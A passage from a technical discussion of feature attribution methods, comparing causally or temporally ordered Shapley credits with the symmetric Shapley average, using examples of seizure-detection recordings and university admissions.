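The closest evidence comes from Frye and colleagues, who trained a network to detect epileptic seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity with 178 time steps. They allowed only the ordering that follows time. The time-ordered credits fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, whereas the Shapley values stayed within a factor of 10 across the recording. Running totals of the time-ordered credits closely matched the accuracy of separate networks trained on only the first part of each recording.

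So the credits correctly measure what each moment adds to the earlier ones, but they do not show that the early moments are special. Each recording is an arbitrary segment of a longer seizure, and a reversed ordering would presumably have given most of the credit to the end. The same caution applies to the first words of a repetitive text.

### One justified ordering or an equal average

The best argument for a justified ordering is that it gives the answer to a question someone might ask. In the running example, switching $x_1$ on changes the output by 2 or by 6, depending on the ordering, and no ordering gives the equal average of 4. Someone might sensibly ask whether gender predicts admission at all, or whether it still does within a department, but an equal average mixes the two answers. When the order of events is recorded, the average also gives weight to orders that did not occur.

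The best argument for the equal average is that the person who chooses the ordering also decides which feature gets credit for the interaction. A university that wants gender to look unimportant can place department first, arguing that applicants chose their departments freely. That claim is a moral and factual judgement, but in the software it looks like a technical setting. Causal orderings are also often uncertain, since working hours can affect a marriage and vice versa. Frye and colleagues warn that wrong causal assumptions cancel the benefits, and they ask users to have an expert check those assumptions. They regard this as a trade-off for flexibility rather than a flaw.

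Axioms cannot determine which ordering to use. Sarpong and Commey observe that even the theorems that single out the straight line fix the class of methods and the path in advance. It matters more whether the reason for choosing an ordering is independent of the credits. The dates on which changes took effect are a strong reason, and well-established causes are a good one. Gradients are a weak reason, because an unrelated term in the model can reverse the ordering, and the result describes neither the history of the input nor its causes.

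An analyst who is fairly sure of an ordering can give it most of the weight instead of all of it. The attributions are still linear in the model because the weights do not depend on the model.
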